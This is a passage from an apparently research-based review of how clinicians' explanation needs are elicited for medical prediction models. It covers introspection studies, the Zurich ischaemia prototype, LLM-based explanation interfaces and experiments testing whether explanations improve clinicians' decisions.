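In another experiment, people read a portfolio about a woman, rated her on four qualities, and estimated how much various facts about her had influenced each rating. For three of the ratings, including how much they liked her, the estimates bore almost no relation to the real influences (the correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.14). The estimates for her intelligence were very accurate (0.94). But people who had never seen the portfolio, and guessed how such facts would affect someone's ratings, were about as accurate on all four qualities (0.98 for intelligence).

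Hypothetical questions, which ask people to predict their own reactions, have the same problem. Nisbett and Wilson describe experiments in which people were less likely to help someone in distress when others were present. The participants denied that the presence of others had affected them. People who had only heard the experiments described predicted that it would not affect them either.

However, this research would lead us to expect fluent but mistaken answers, whereas the Norwegian clinicians gave no answers that the developers could use. It is therefore more useful as a warning about interviews that seem to succeed, such as those in Toronto, than as an explanation of why the Norwegian ones failed. Nisbett and Wilson also make an exception for people who have learned formal rules for their judgements. Clinical psychologists, for example, could say fairly well how much weight they gave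 to different test scores, probably because their teachers had told them how to weigh them. Observers in the General Movement Assessment also learn a rule, to look for fidgety movements, so an interviewer might hear that rule and miss whatever else a physiotherapist relies on.

### Later criticism of Nisbett and Wilson

Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong about their reasons. More recent work has found situations in which people do much better. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between pairs of homes or pairs of films, each described by nine attributes such as size or quality of plot. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that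 best fitted their choices. The average correlations were 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies with homes, and 0.57 with films. Participants were also more accurate than observers who had seen all their choices, so they were not just guessing from general knowledge.

These participants had a list of attributes in front of them. A ward doctor who weighs age, diagnoses and earlier admissions has a similar list, but a physiotherapist who watches an infant move does not. Interviews may therefore work better for models that use tabular data than for models that use video.

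The way an interviewer asks also matters. Johansson et al. (2006), in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, had 80 people choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph, and asked them to explain their choice. The participants noticed only 27.5% of the swaps, and often gave reasons for a choice they had not made. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the experiment, but for some choices they handed back the photograph face down. Before the person looked at it, the interviewer helped them recall the moment of choosing, including what they had seen, heard and felt. With this help, people detected 80% of the swaps. The interview also gave them more time to recall the face before they saw the wrong one, which may account for part of the improvement.

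Sceptics who cite the stocking experiment also face a philosophical objection. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that they confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that only the process is a proper object of introspection, so a shopper who does not know that position affected the choice has not failed at introspection. The distinction matters little to a development team, which needs to know what influences clinicians either way.

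### An imagined situation or a mistaken question

If the mock-ups failed because the clinicians had to imagine the situation, they probably lacked a disagreement between the clinicians and the model, rather than a real patient. The first infant was a real patient, and the clinicians only shrugged at the score.

The clinicians accepted the graph, which suggests that the developers may also have asked about something the clinicians did not need. Teams that start from a model can easily make this mistake. In *Clash of Requirements*, a case study of an image-recognition project at a maritime company, the data scientists focused on the model's accuracy and expected users to adapt to its limits, while the designers asked whether it met users' needs at all.

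Still, Hanne asked what the score was based on, so the developers may have been right that clinicians would want some explanation of the prediction, even if they misjudged how much technical detail clinicians wanted.

In the Norwegian case, Hanne's question arose during real work, with the developers watching and no set question to answer. We would expect this if the clinicians' expertise was tacit, if they had struggled to imagine the situation, or if the developers had asked the wrong question, so the case does not distinguish between these three causes. It is clear evidence only against the fourth, that clinicians must first learn about machine learning.

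### A study that could separate the causes

A hospital could test the causes with 48 ward doctors who have never used a prediction model, and a simple readmission score fitted to its past records. Each doctor would have a half-hour interview. The researchers would vary three things at random, which makes eight combinations with six doctors in each:

- **Lesson.** Half of the doctors first learn for 30 minutes how prediction models work and go wrong. The others have a lesson of the same length on something unrelated. If ignorance was the problem, the taught doctors should give more usable answers.
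- **Patient.** Half discuss a patient they discharged that week, and half an invented one. In both cases the score contradicts the doctor's estimate, so that the patient is the only difference. If imagining was the problem, the doctors with a real patient should do better.
- **Question.** Half hear, "What should the system explain about this score?" The others hear, "How would you find out whether you or the score is right?" If the developers' question was mistaken, the doctors who hear about their own work should do better.

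Two engineers who do not know which group a doctor was in would judge whether each answer says what to explain and which aspect of it matters. They should not score doctors by the number of requests, because doctors who accept every explanation offered would then score highest.

To test for tacit expertise, the researchers would give each doctor, after the interview, the score and record of another of the doctor's own patients, watch what the doctor checks, and then ask about each check. *A Work-Centered Approach for Cyber-Physical-Social System Design* (2021) did something similar with aerospace inspectors. General interviews produced general knowledge, while questions about each action, such as how the inspector had come to a decision, gave insight into tacit knowledge. If a doctor can now explain a check they did not mention in the interview, the interview failed to bring it up. If they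 still cannot explain it, it is probably tacit.

Every doctor counts in all three comparisons, so each comparison is between 24 doctors and 24 others. If 25% of one group and 65% of the other gave a usable answer, the study would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would miss many smaller effects and provide little evidence about combinations, such as whether teaching helps only with invented patients. It would not test time pressure, because all the doctors would have the same half hour. The researchers would also need to repeat it with a model that uses images or video, where clinicians may find their judgements harder to describe.

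## Whether needs stated in advance match what clinicians later use

Clear answers in an interview can mislead a team if clinicians want something else once they have the system in front of them. This seems to have happened in the neurological intensive care unit of the University Hospital Zurich, where Bienefeld, Boss and colleagues followed clinicians and developers for over a year, from October 2020, while they designed a prediction tool together (*Solving the explainable AI conundrum by bridging clinicians’ needs and developers’ goals*, 2023).

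### The Zurich prototype

Days after an aneurysm bursts in the brain, part of the brain can lose its blood supply, which doctors call delayed cerebral ischaemia. The Zurich tool estimates the risk of this happening within the next 48 hours by averaging two models. One uses information known at admission, such as age, diabetes and several standard grades for the severity of the bleeding. The other uses repeated blood measurements, such as creatinine and white blood cells.

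The researchers first surveyed 95 of the unit's physicians and nurses, who had watched a video about the planned tool and read about a patient with ambiguous symptoms. The clinicians were keen to use it (averaging 6.4 on a scale from 1 to 7) and agreed with the developers that explanation mattered. Three clinicians and three developers then held a focus group on what would make the tool explainable. A senior doctor said that after a high score from the tool they had to "see within minutes if [the results] make sense" and decide whether to order an emergency scan.

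The researchers finished with 11 interviews. In seven of them, clinicians thought aloud while looking at a prototype. It showed one patient's combined risk as 0.8, a bar chart of Shapley values (the contributions that SHAP computes) for the admission data, and a heat map of how much each blood value had raised or lowered the risk at each point in time.

One senior doctor said that the bar chart made sense, but objected to the heat map: "I don't need to know all this, I am not a mathematician." This doctor wanted to know whether the result made sense clinically. That included what the staff had done on a day when the risk was high, whether the ischaemia occurred, and whether the risk would fall after a dose of mannitol, a drug that lowers pressure in the skull. Clinicians looked for this kind of background in the patient's ordinary record, which they opened alongside the tool.

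### Three differences between clinicians and developers

Bienefeld and colleagues attribute the mismatch to three differences in how the two groups thought about explanation:

- **Purpose.** Developers wanted clinicians to understand what the model was doing. Clinicians wanted to judge whether its result was plausible for this patient.
- **Source of truth.** Developers relied on the data. Clinicians relied more on the patient, and treated the prediction as one piece of evidence. The tool had no input for a patient's sudden inability to move an arm, for example, and one doctor asked for a way to enter such findings.
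- **New or established knowledge.** Developers hoped the model would discover unknown patterns. Clinicians trusted relationships that medical research had already confirmed.

The last difference is the hardest to settle. One doctor saw that a high white blood cell count had raised the score, knew of no such link, and wondered whether it was a random correlation. The doubt was sensible because the developers had trained the models on only 143 patients and chosen the inputs from 60 candidates. But doctors who accept only familiar reasons will also reject real discoveries, as another doctor recognised when creatinine kept appearing. Bienefeld and colleagues cite a sepsis warning system whose alerts had to wait until symptoms appeared, because clinicians did not trust it before then. This delay removed much of the benefit of an early warning.

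The comparison includes only four developers (one data scientist, one designer and two software engineers), so their views may not be typical of people who build models.

### Whether the need changed or only its form

Before the prototype existed, a doctor in the focus group asked to see quickly whether a result made sense. The doctor who rejected the heat map asked for nearly the same thing. On this reading, clinicians stated their need correctly from the start, and the developers misjudged which display would meet it.

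Other studies support this reading. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) describes an experiment in which 63 surgeons and physicians judged a system's output alone, with a SHAP chart, or with a SHAP chart and a clinical explanation. The version with the clinical explanation scored significantly higher than the other two on trust, satisfaction and acceptance. *CHiRPE* (2026) asked clinical experts to rate explanations of a program that analyses text. They rated standard SHAP charts of single words lowest, and charts that grouped the contributions by symptom and added a short written summary highest.

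However, a clinical explanation adds medical content as well as a new form, so whether the need "stayed the same" depends on how broadly a team words it. "Clinicians must be able to check whether a score makes sense" would have been right throughout the Zurich project. But the template by Köhl and colleagues requires a team to name a specific aspect, and the team has to build either "how much each blood value contributed" or "what happened to the patient when the risk was high". The clinicians' early statements were accurate but too general to choose between them.

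Clinicians accepted the bar chart, so they did not reject Shapley values as such. The chart showed severity grades that doctors had assigned themselves and knew from research to predict ischaemia. The heat map showed blood values with no such established link, in a denser format. Changes in the measurements over time were probably not the problem, because in the American survey reported in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, the attributions that participants preferred also covered particular hours of a patient's stay. But those charts showed mostly familiar danger signs, such as a fast heart rate.

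Familiar reasons are not evidence that a model is better. In the Zurich tool, clinicians accepted the explanation of the model based on admission data, although it ranked patients slightly less well than the model based on blood values (areas under the curve of 0.68 and 0.73). That difference could easily be due to chance.

The study also cannot show how far individual clinicians changed their minds, because it compares a survey of 95 people with seven later sessions and does not match each person's answers across the two. The sessions were held by video call, and nobody had used the prototype to treat patients. The seven clinicians were much closer to real use than the survey respondents, but they too were only saying what they would need.

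As with the Dutch paediatricians, the explanations people give may not be the kind they want to receive. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025), participants often justified a diagnosis by ruling out alternatives, but experts gave such explanations low scores.

### Explanations at every point of a program

A team can offer many explanations and record which ones people open, instead of asking them to predict their needs. Deters and colleagues tried this in an earlier study by adding an explainer to a program. The explainer offered explanations of various aspects at every point, and they tracked which ones participants requested. Opening an explanation interrupts the task, which counteracts the why-not mentality. Deters and colleagues still consider the method impractical because someone has to write explanations for the whole system in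 advance.

Preparing the explanations should take much less work for a prediction model. An office program with 100 screens and five explanations for each would need 500 texts, but the readmission model has one screen, and software can compute most of its explanations. A team could put five buttons next to the score to show which inputs raised it, how it has changed since yesterday, how certain it is, which past patients were similar, and whose records the developers used. Only the last needs a written text, which can be the same for every patient.

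Counts of how often doctors open an explanation need interpretation. A doctor who opens the list of inputs 40 times may find it useful or may be looking for something it does not contain, and one who never opens it may not need it or may be trusting wrong scores without checking. Deters and colleagues add that a team can sometimes remove the confusion behind a need for explanation by making the program easier to use, without adding an explanation.

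### Explanation by dialogue

Developers could let clinicians ask questions in their own words instead of choosing explanations in advance. In *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue*, Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues (2022) interviewed 26 people who already used methods such as LIME and SHAP in their work. Fourteen were doctors who also did research, and the others were policy researchers. All but one said that conversations with a model were important, and 24 raised the idea themselves. They were frustrated that an explanation appeared once and they could not ask follow-up questions.

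Most participants agreed on several conditions for such a dialogue:

| Condition | Participants who agreed (of 26) |
|---|---|
| Users do not have to write commands to get an explanation | 24 |
| The system describes how accurate its explanation is | 24 |
| It remembers the conversation, so users can ask follow-up questions | 23 |
| It answers in real time | 21 |
| It decides which explanation method to use | 17 |

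The second condition is notable because these people regularly used explanations. One complained, "I don't know anything about how correct the explanation is!" Only 11 understood the technical details of LIME, and none understood those of any other method.

This is good evidence about the faults of existing explanations, which the participants knew from experience. Their enthusiasm for dialogue is weaker evidence, because they had not used a dialogue system. A ward doctor also has less time for a conversation than a researcher studying a model, and may not know what to ask. Hanne asked her question in the Norwegian clinic only after a surprising score, and a chat window would probably have gone unused during the first infant's examination.

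### Explanations from language models

Large language models have since made such conversations possible. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) compared a chat assistant with a dashboard of charts and controls. Both explained the same model of heart disease with the same methods, so they differed only in how users got the explanation.

Five people with backgrounds in health care or public health completed tasks with both a dashboard and a chat assistant. When asked which input had mattered most for a particular patient, four gave the right kind of answer with the chat assistant. With the dashboard, all five instead named the input that mattered most to the model overall, because the charts for the patient and for the whole model were side by side. Participants typically rated the chat assistant two points higher on a five-point scale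 for ease of use, clarity and understanding, but typical ratings for trust and likely future use were equal. The participant with the most clinical experience rated both tools the same.

All three interviewed participants wanted a tool that combined the two. This is more moderate than the near-unanimous call for dialogue in 2022, perhaps because these participants had tried a chat assistant. But the sample is tiny, mostly students and recent graduates, and Barbu and colleagues had excluded five other people who showed signs of using AI to answer or of taking part only for the money. One remaining participant named the language model when asked which model made the predictions. Someone who makes this mistake may judge a risk score's reliability by how well the chat assistant writes.

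Samimi and colleagues (2025) ran a larger study of a chat interface for diabetes risk, with 30 participants. According to Barbu and colleagues, participants found that conversation helped them understand the model's assessments, but the study did not compare the chat interface with a dashboard. *Stakeholder Perspectives on the Integration of AI in Diabetes Care* notes that 23 of the participants were nurses and only two were physicians, and that the researchers recruited all of them online.

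Language models can play quite different parts in an explanation, with different risks:

- **Choosing the method.** In the assistant by Barbu and colleagues, the language model only decides which of 20 functions to run. It never sees the results, which the program prints in fixed templates, so it cannot alter them.
- **Putting an explanation into words.** *ContextualSHAP* (2025) adds text from a language model to SHAP charts. In a preliminary test, lay people's average score for understanding rose from 1.55 to 3.28. Generic text had already raised it to 2.64, so most of the gain came from having any text at all.
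- **Adding documented background.** In *Redefining digital health interfaces with large language models*, a language model calculates a patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease with an existing score, QRisk3. It then uses the paper that introduced the score to explain why certain inputs are in it.
- **Giving medical reasons.** Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, propose systems that explain why a recommendation makes sense, in addition to or instead of how the algorithm reached it. They based the proposal on a review of research on explanation, fieldwork with six home-care nurses in Germany and interviews with six AI experts. They illustrate it with mock-ups.

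The proposal by Meske and colleagues comes closest to what the Zurich clinicians asked for, but is also the riskiest. The doctor who doubted the link with white blood cells did so because the heat map showed an unfamiliar reason without a justification. A language model could easily have produced a plausible story about inflammation, which might have removed the doubt whether or not the correlation was real. Meske and colleagues ask how to keep such explanations faithful, and who is responsible when an understandable but imperfect one informs a serious decision.

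### What a team still has to specify

A team that generates explanations on request still has to write requirements, because someone must choose the 20 functions and the system cannot answer questions that none of them covers. On 25 test questions that no function covered, the language model that Barbu and colleagues used in their study responded correctly in 64% of cases, and the best of the six they tested did so in 92%.

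The remaining requirements concern limits on the answers more than their content. For the readmission model, they might look like this:

| What to specify | Example |
|---|---|
| Accuracy to the model | Every number comes from the model or the attribution software, and the language model cannot change it |
| The right patient | Each answer shows the patient's name and the time of the score, and the system asks if the doctor has not named a patient |
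| The source of a reason | The screen separates what the model used from general medical background |
| Questions to decline | The system does not predict what a treatment would do, because the model learned only correlations |
| Time | Nine out of ten answers appear within four seconds |

The second row is necessary because, in tests by Barbu and colleagues, two of the six language models sometimes picked patient 0 or 1 without telling the user when a request did not specify a patient. A correct explanation of the wrong patient's score could do more harm than no explanation. The fourth row excludes the Zurich doctor's question about mannitol because Bienefeld and colleagues warn that clinicians could mistake a lower score for a lower real risk.

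Four seconds is realistic for the computer, since the best language model in the tests answered nine out of ten requests within that time, although its slowest answer took 33 seconds. The clinician's reading time is harder to set. Participants in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction* wanted key information at a glance in urgent care and found written reasoning more useful when they had time. For cardiology, *Prescribing a dose of transparency* suggests showing a SHAP chart by default, with counterfactuals one click away for doubtful or serious cases. A nurse interviewed for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* thought that a suggested bed needed less explanation than a diagnosis of pneumonia. The Rotterdam study of lung fibrosis found that needs can also change during one patient's care, so a time limit for the first diagnosis may not suit a check-up a year later.

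### Comparing wishes with records of use

The most direct test would compare the explanations clinicians said they wanted with a log of the ones they opened once the tool was in use. No such comparison seems to have been published in 2025 or 2026.

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* provides the nearest evidence, from a simulation that recorded where physicians looked when they saw AI recommendations with four kinds of explanation at once. How often physicians looked at an explanation did not correlate with how useful they rated it afterwards. So even people who have just used an explanation may not report its role accurately. But looking is an imperfect measure of use, since a physician may look repeatedly at a chart because it is confusing.

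Logs have similar limits. *Physicians’ use of a digital tool with information views* analysed logs from a trial of a tool that helps doctors review complex patients' records. The logs showed when a doctor opened a view and moved to another, but not whether a click was deliberate. The tool made no predictions, and the doctors were following the trial's instructions.

Clinicians' habits also change with experience. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (2019) describes Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning tool for detecting sepsis. Clinicians may have trusted the model too much early in the pilot, but they adjusted over time. Nurses got into the habit of opening the patient's record before calling the emergency physician, much as the Zurich clinicians did with their prototype. A log from the first weeks could therefore record needs that later disappear, and miss checks that clinicians make in other software.

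A hospital could make the missing comparison with the five buttons on the readmission screen. Before the launch, each doctor would rank the five explanations by how often they expected to use them. The hospital would log each doctor's clicks for six months, leave out the first month, and ask doctors about a small sample of the explanations they opened, soon after they opened them. Comparing each doctor's ranking with their own clicks would avoid the main weakness of the Zurich comparison. If doctors could also type questions that no button covered, the log would include needs the developers had not foreseen.

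## Whether explanations that clinicians accept lead to better decisions

Clinicians can ask for an explanation and open it every day without making better decisions. Studies often cannot show whether decisions improve because they collect only clinicians' opinions. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* (2026), 12 cardiologists read reports explaining how a model had classified heartbeats. Eleven agreed that the reports increased trust in the prediction, and nine said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid, but the study did not compare their diagnoses with and without it. *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* (2026) reports that five clinicians gave SHAP charts average ratings of 3.6 to 4.6 out of 5, but warns against reading this as evidence of clinical benefit.

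### The argument for measuring decisions

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that current explanation methods can fail in ways that mislead whoever is treating the patient. For decisions about individual patients, they therefore consider it a false hope that explainable AI will win the trust of staff, show how predictions come about and reduce bias. They recommend rigorously testing the models instead, on both the developers' own data and data from elsewhere, and caution against requiring explainability for clinical use.

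A team that accepts this argument can still offer explanations, but it has to show that they improve decisions. For the readmission model, it might have to show that doctors who see the explanation correct more of the model's wrong scores than doctors who see only the score, without rejecting more of the right ones. A hospital could test this on past patients, since it knows which of them were readmitted. It would need about 190 judgements of wrong scores to detect a rise from 30% to 50% in the share that doctors correct, and more if a few doctors made them all.

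Asking people which explanations they prefer is a poor substitute for testing their decisions, as Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*. They asked lay people whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on a photographed plate. A simulated AI that was right three times out of four explained its answer with either a list of the ingredients it had recognised or four photographs of plates it classed as similar. Most people preferred the AI with the ingredient lists and trusted it more. But when the AI was wrong, people gave the right answer 63% of the time with the photographs and 48% with the lists. The photographs could reveal errors, such as when the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce.

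The result also depended on the task. When other participants had to predict the AI's answer, a common way of testing explanations, most preferred the photographs. Eight of 11 people who thought aloud while making the real decision also preferred them. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that talking made these people pay more attention to the explanations. If so, clinicians may read explanations less closely on the ward than in think-aloud sessions such as those with the oncologists in Madrid.

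Researchers in health care have not agreed on what to measure instead. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) analysed 82 studies in which people evaluated explanations from working AI systems. Most work in the field measures understanding, trust and performance, but researchers define such properties differently and have little guidance on which to measure when. Of the 274 health-care papers that reached the last stage of selection, the reviewers excluded 84 because they had no evaluation with users and 39 because they did not evaluate the explanation.

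### Experiments with clinicians

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a bad model. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states judged written cases of acute respiratory failure with chest X-rays. They estimated how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. They judged two cases without AI, then six with a model's predictions, and the predictions were systematically biased in three of those six. A random half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations.

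Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows the change in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations offset only about two points of the damage done by the biased model, and even that could be due to chance. Regulators had recommended explanations as a way to limit such damage. Jabbour said in Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that better explanation tools would take much discussion among experts from different disciplines.

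Later experiments with images mostly found that the prediction helped and the explanation added little. In one of the better studies covered by the 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and heat maps. The gain from adding heat maps could be due to chance. The reviewers judged only eight studies, about one in six, to have a low risk of bias.

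Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, had ten British clinicians estimate fetal age from ultrasound images. Their average error was 23.5 days when they worked alone and 15.7 days when they saw the model's estimate. It fell to 14.3 days when they also saw which parts of earlier images the model had compared with the new one, but again this last improvement could be due to chance. The model's error was 9.4 days, so most clinicians would have done better to follow it more closely, but the explanations did not significantly change how much they relied on it.

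Results varied widely around the average, and some clinicians did worse with the explanations than without them. Those who said afterwards that the explanations had helped tended to be the ones who had improved, so in this study acceptance was a sign of better decisions. Nicolson and colleagues contrast this with research by Nagendran and colleagues on prescribing, which found no such link. Age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit, so an interview before the project would probably not have identified them.

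*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) found a larger benefit from explanations in words. The researchers randomly divided 101 US radiologists into four groups. Each radiologist wrote diagnoses for 20 published cases with CT or MRI images. One group worked alone, and the other three each had advice from GPT-4, now an old language model, in a different format.

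| Advice | Radiologists' gain over no advice | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 5.0 points (could be chance) | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, with short reasons | 2.5 points (could be chance) | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with a step-by-step argument | 12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the reasons given with the wrong diagnosis were correct. Part of the advantage of the step-by-step format arose because the language model was right more often when it wrote out an argument (80% of cases) than when it gave only a diagnosis (75%). When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases that the model got right in every format or wrong in every format, the advantage was no longer significant. But this also removed the cases in which the format mattered most, and the step-by-step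 format still did better in another analysis that allowed for the model's mistakes.

Doctors seem more likely to request a ranked list than any other format. It resembles the way they are used to reasoning, and the radiologist who designed an explanation with the AI-DEC cards asked for one. A team that relied on requests could easily have built this format, which in this experiment brought the least benefit and the most deference to wrong advice.

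Clinicians also follow advice that they say they distrust. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), participants, mostly nurses, trusted wrong recommendations less on average than right ones, but accepted half of the wrong ones. By contrast, 223 dermatologists in an earlier study relied little on AI advice of any kind. The results may differ because the dermatologists were judging images in their own specialty.

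Expertise only partly protects clinicians from wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The researchers chose the error rate, so these results do not show how often AI misleads radiologists in practice.

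### Evidence without a recommendation

Miller thinks part of the problem is that systems usually recommend one answer and then justify it. The doctor can accept or reject the answer but gets little help considering alternatives. Miller proposes Evaluative AI, in which the system would rule out unlikely diagnoses and show the evidence for and against whichever of the several plausible ones the doctor wants to examine. Miller's example is a skin spot that could be melanoma, basal cell carcinoma or actinic keratosis, a rough patch caused by sun damage. The proposal draws on research suggesting that experts form a hypothesis, look for data that fit or contradict it, and revise it. Miller intends it for decisions that have serious consequences and allow enough time to think.

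Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, calculated such evidence with a measure called weight of evidence. For a hypothesis h and a feature x, it is

woe(h | x) = log [ P(x | h) / P(x | not h) ].

Suppose 60% of melanomas and 15% of other spots have an irregular border. The ratio is 4, and its natural logarithm, about 1.4, is the feature's weight in favour of melanoma. A feature found in 10% of melanomas and 40% of other spots has a weight of about −1.4, which counts against melanoma. If the features are independent, their weights can be added. Doctors can also ignore a feature they know to be irrelevant, such as dense hair in the photograph. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a tool that uses this method for images of skin cancer, but its developers had not tested it with users.

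Le and colleagues had 302 lay people judge whether each of 12 houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw a model's answer and the evidence for it. Another saw the same evidence without the answer, and a third saw the evidence for all three prices.

| | Answer and its evidence | Evidence only, answer hidden | Evidence for all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
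| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Brier score (0 is perfect) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Minutes taken | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability someone gives and what turns out to be true. The third group had the best Brier score and took no longer than the others. But evidence can mislead people as much as a recommendation can. For one expensive house, the evidence pointed to "medium", and all participants chose "medium".

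The researchers had also selected the houses so that the model was wrong about half of them, which favours any design that makes people disagree with the model. If the percentages in the table stayed the same for a better model, the recommendation would lead to fewer mistakes once the model was right more than about three-quarters of the time. The threshold is probably lower, because people who reject a wrong answer may choose another wrong one. The cerebral palsy model was right about nine in ten of its test infants.

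*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) reports a less favourable result from an experiment in which 375 lay people estimated how likely it was that each of four Germans earned more than the median income, using 20 facts such as age and education. Participants who could press a button to see evidence for and against had an average Brier score of 0.23 (lower is better), compared with 0.20 for those without help and 0.17 for those who saw only a recommendation. These differences could be due to chance. Participants with the button also took about ten seconds longer per estimate than the groups without evidence, and only 63% of them opened the evidence every time.

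The two experiments tested different things. The income task had only two outcomes, so evidence against a high income was also evidence for a low one, and participants had few hypotheses to explore. Participants also saw the evidence only if they asked for it, which is closer to what Miller proposed but lets people ignore it.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, looked at the kinds of mistake people make. They had 290 lay people decide whether a given theme was present among 16 words, with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Two measures separate a person's skill from their caution. If H is the share of real themes they accept, F the share of false themes they accept, and Z converts a share into its position on the normal curve, then

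d′ = Z(H) − Z(F) and c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)].

A clinician who flags 84% of ill infants and 16% of healthy ones has a d′ of 2 and a c of 0. One who flags 93% and 31% is equally good at telling ill infants from healthy ones, so d′ is the same, but needs less evidence before raising an alarm, so c is −0.5.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who saw a recommendation, with or without an explanation, required less evidence than people without AI. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation required about as much as those without AI. They also took the longest, 48.5 seconds per decision compared with 28.9 for those who saw only a recommendation. Knowledge of the task improved people's skill but did not stop them from requiring less evidence when they saw a recommendation.

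Benk and Miller regard this shift as a danger, but whether it is one depends on how cautious people were beforehand and which mistake does more harm. Their participants were initially very cautious (c was about 1.2), so needing less evidence may have been an improvement. In a screening programme for infants, a missed case may be worse than a false alarm. The result without a recommendation is also less certain than it sounds, because its margin of error includes a shift as large as the one caused by a recommendation alone.

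None of these experiments involved clinicians, and the house and word tasks had no consequences for anyone other than the participants. The radiologists' ranked list is the closest clinical comparison, but ranking entries by likelihood still amounts to recommending the first one.

### Evaluative requirements

Sporsem and colleagues used Miller's proposal to interpret the Norwegian timeline. An evaluative requirement, as they define it, specifies how an AI system must present evidence and what users must be able to do with it, so that users can form, test and revise their own hypotheses by comparing the system's output with their own assessment. A feature attribution meets this requirement only if it gives a clinician something to check. The ward doctor who sees "earlier admissions +0.08" can confirm the number of admissions in the record, but not whether 0.08 is a sensible weight.

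The timeline resembles Miller's Evaluative AI because the clinicians decide which moments to examine and what to make of them. It does not fully match Miller's proposal, since it accompanies a single risk score and does not give evidence for and against other explanations of what the infant is doing.

Sporsem and colleagues compare the timeline with findings by Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, a field study of radiologists in three departments of a large US hospital. The AI tools' results often contradicted the radiologists' first judgement, and the tools gave no reason. The radiologists who diagnosed lung cancer developed what the researchers call interrogation practices. They examined the regions of the CT image that the tool had marked as abnormal, related these to their own findings and then decided. The radiologists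 in the breast cancer and bone age departments did not do this and rarely let the AI's results influence their final judgement.

This is good evidence that professionals can question a model without knowing how it works, but do not always do so. Like the Norwegian case, it shows how clinicians worked with the results but not whether their diagnoses became more accurate.

Sporsem and colleagues classify evaluative requirements inconsistently. In their discussion they call them non-functional, like explainability requirements, but in their conclusion they call them system functions and a distinct class of functional requirements. Both descriptions make sense at different levels. "Ward doctors can check a score against their own assessment within one minute" is a non-functional requirement, while "The screen shows a timeline, and a click replays the clip" is a functional one.

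The choice matters because teams that work in short cycles tend to postpone non-functional requirements, as Sporsem and colleagues point out. But if a team records only the function, it can tick off the requirement once the timeline works, even if nobody can use it to judge a prediction. The safest course is to record both and to test whether clinicians can judge predictions by showing them scores that the team knows to be wrong.

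### A second look or undue deference

Hanne responded to the 76% score for infant eight by asking, "What did I miss?" This could mean that the system worked, because the score prompted a second assessment but did not overturn the clinicians' opinion. By contrast, the radiologists misled by wrong mammogram suggestions changed their ratings.

But asking the question also means assuming that the mistake was Hanne's. Sporsem and colleagues concede that clinicians who disagree with the system may look for an error in their own reasoning instead of doubting the AI. The new assessment does not show whether she was wrong, because she knew the score when she did it and may have judged the infant's movements more strictly as a result. A colleague who had not seen the score could have done it instead.

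For the second infant, the model rated the risk lower than the clinicians did, but there is no report that Hanne cancelled the extra examination already planned. If this pattern is typical, the model can make clinicians more cautious but not less. That limits the harm when the model misses a case, but it also means that false alarms lead to more appointments. At the error rate in its test, the model would raise one or two false alarms a year among the clinic's roughly 27 healthy infants.

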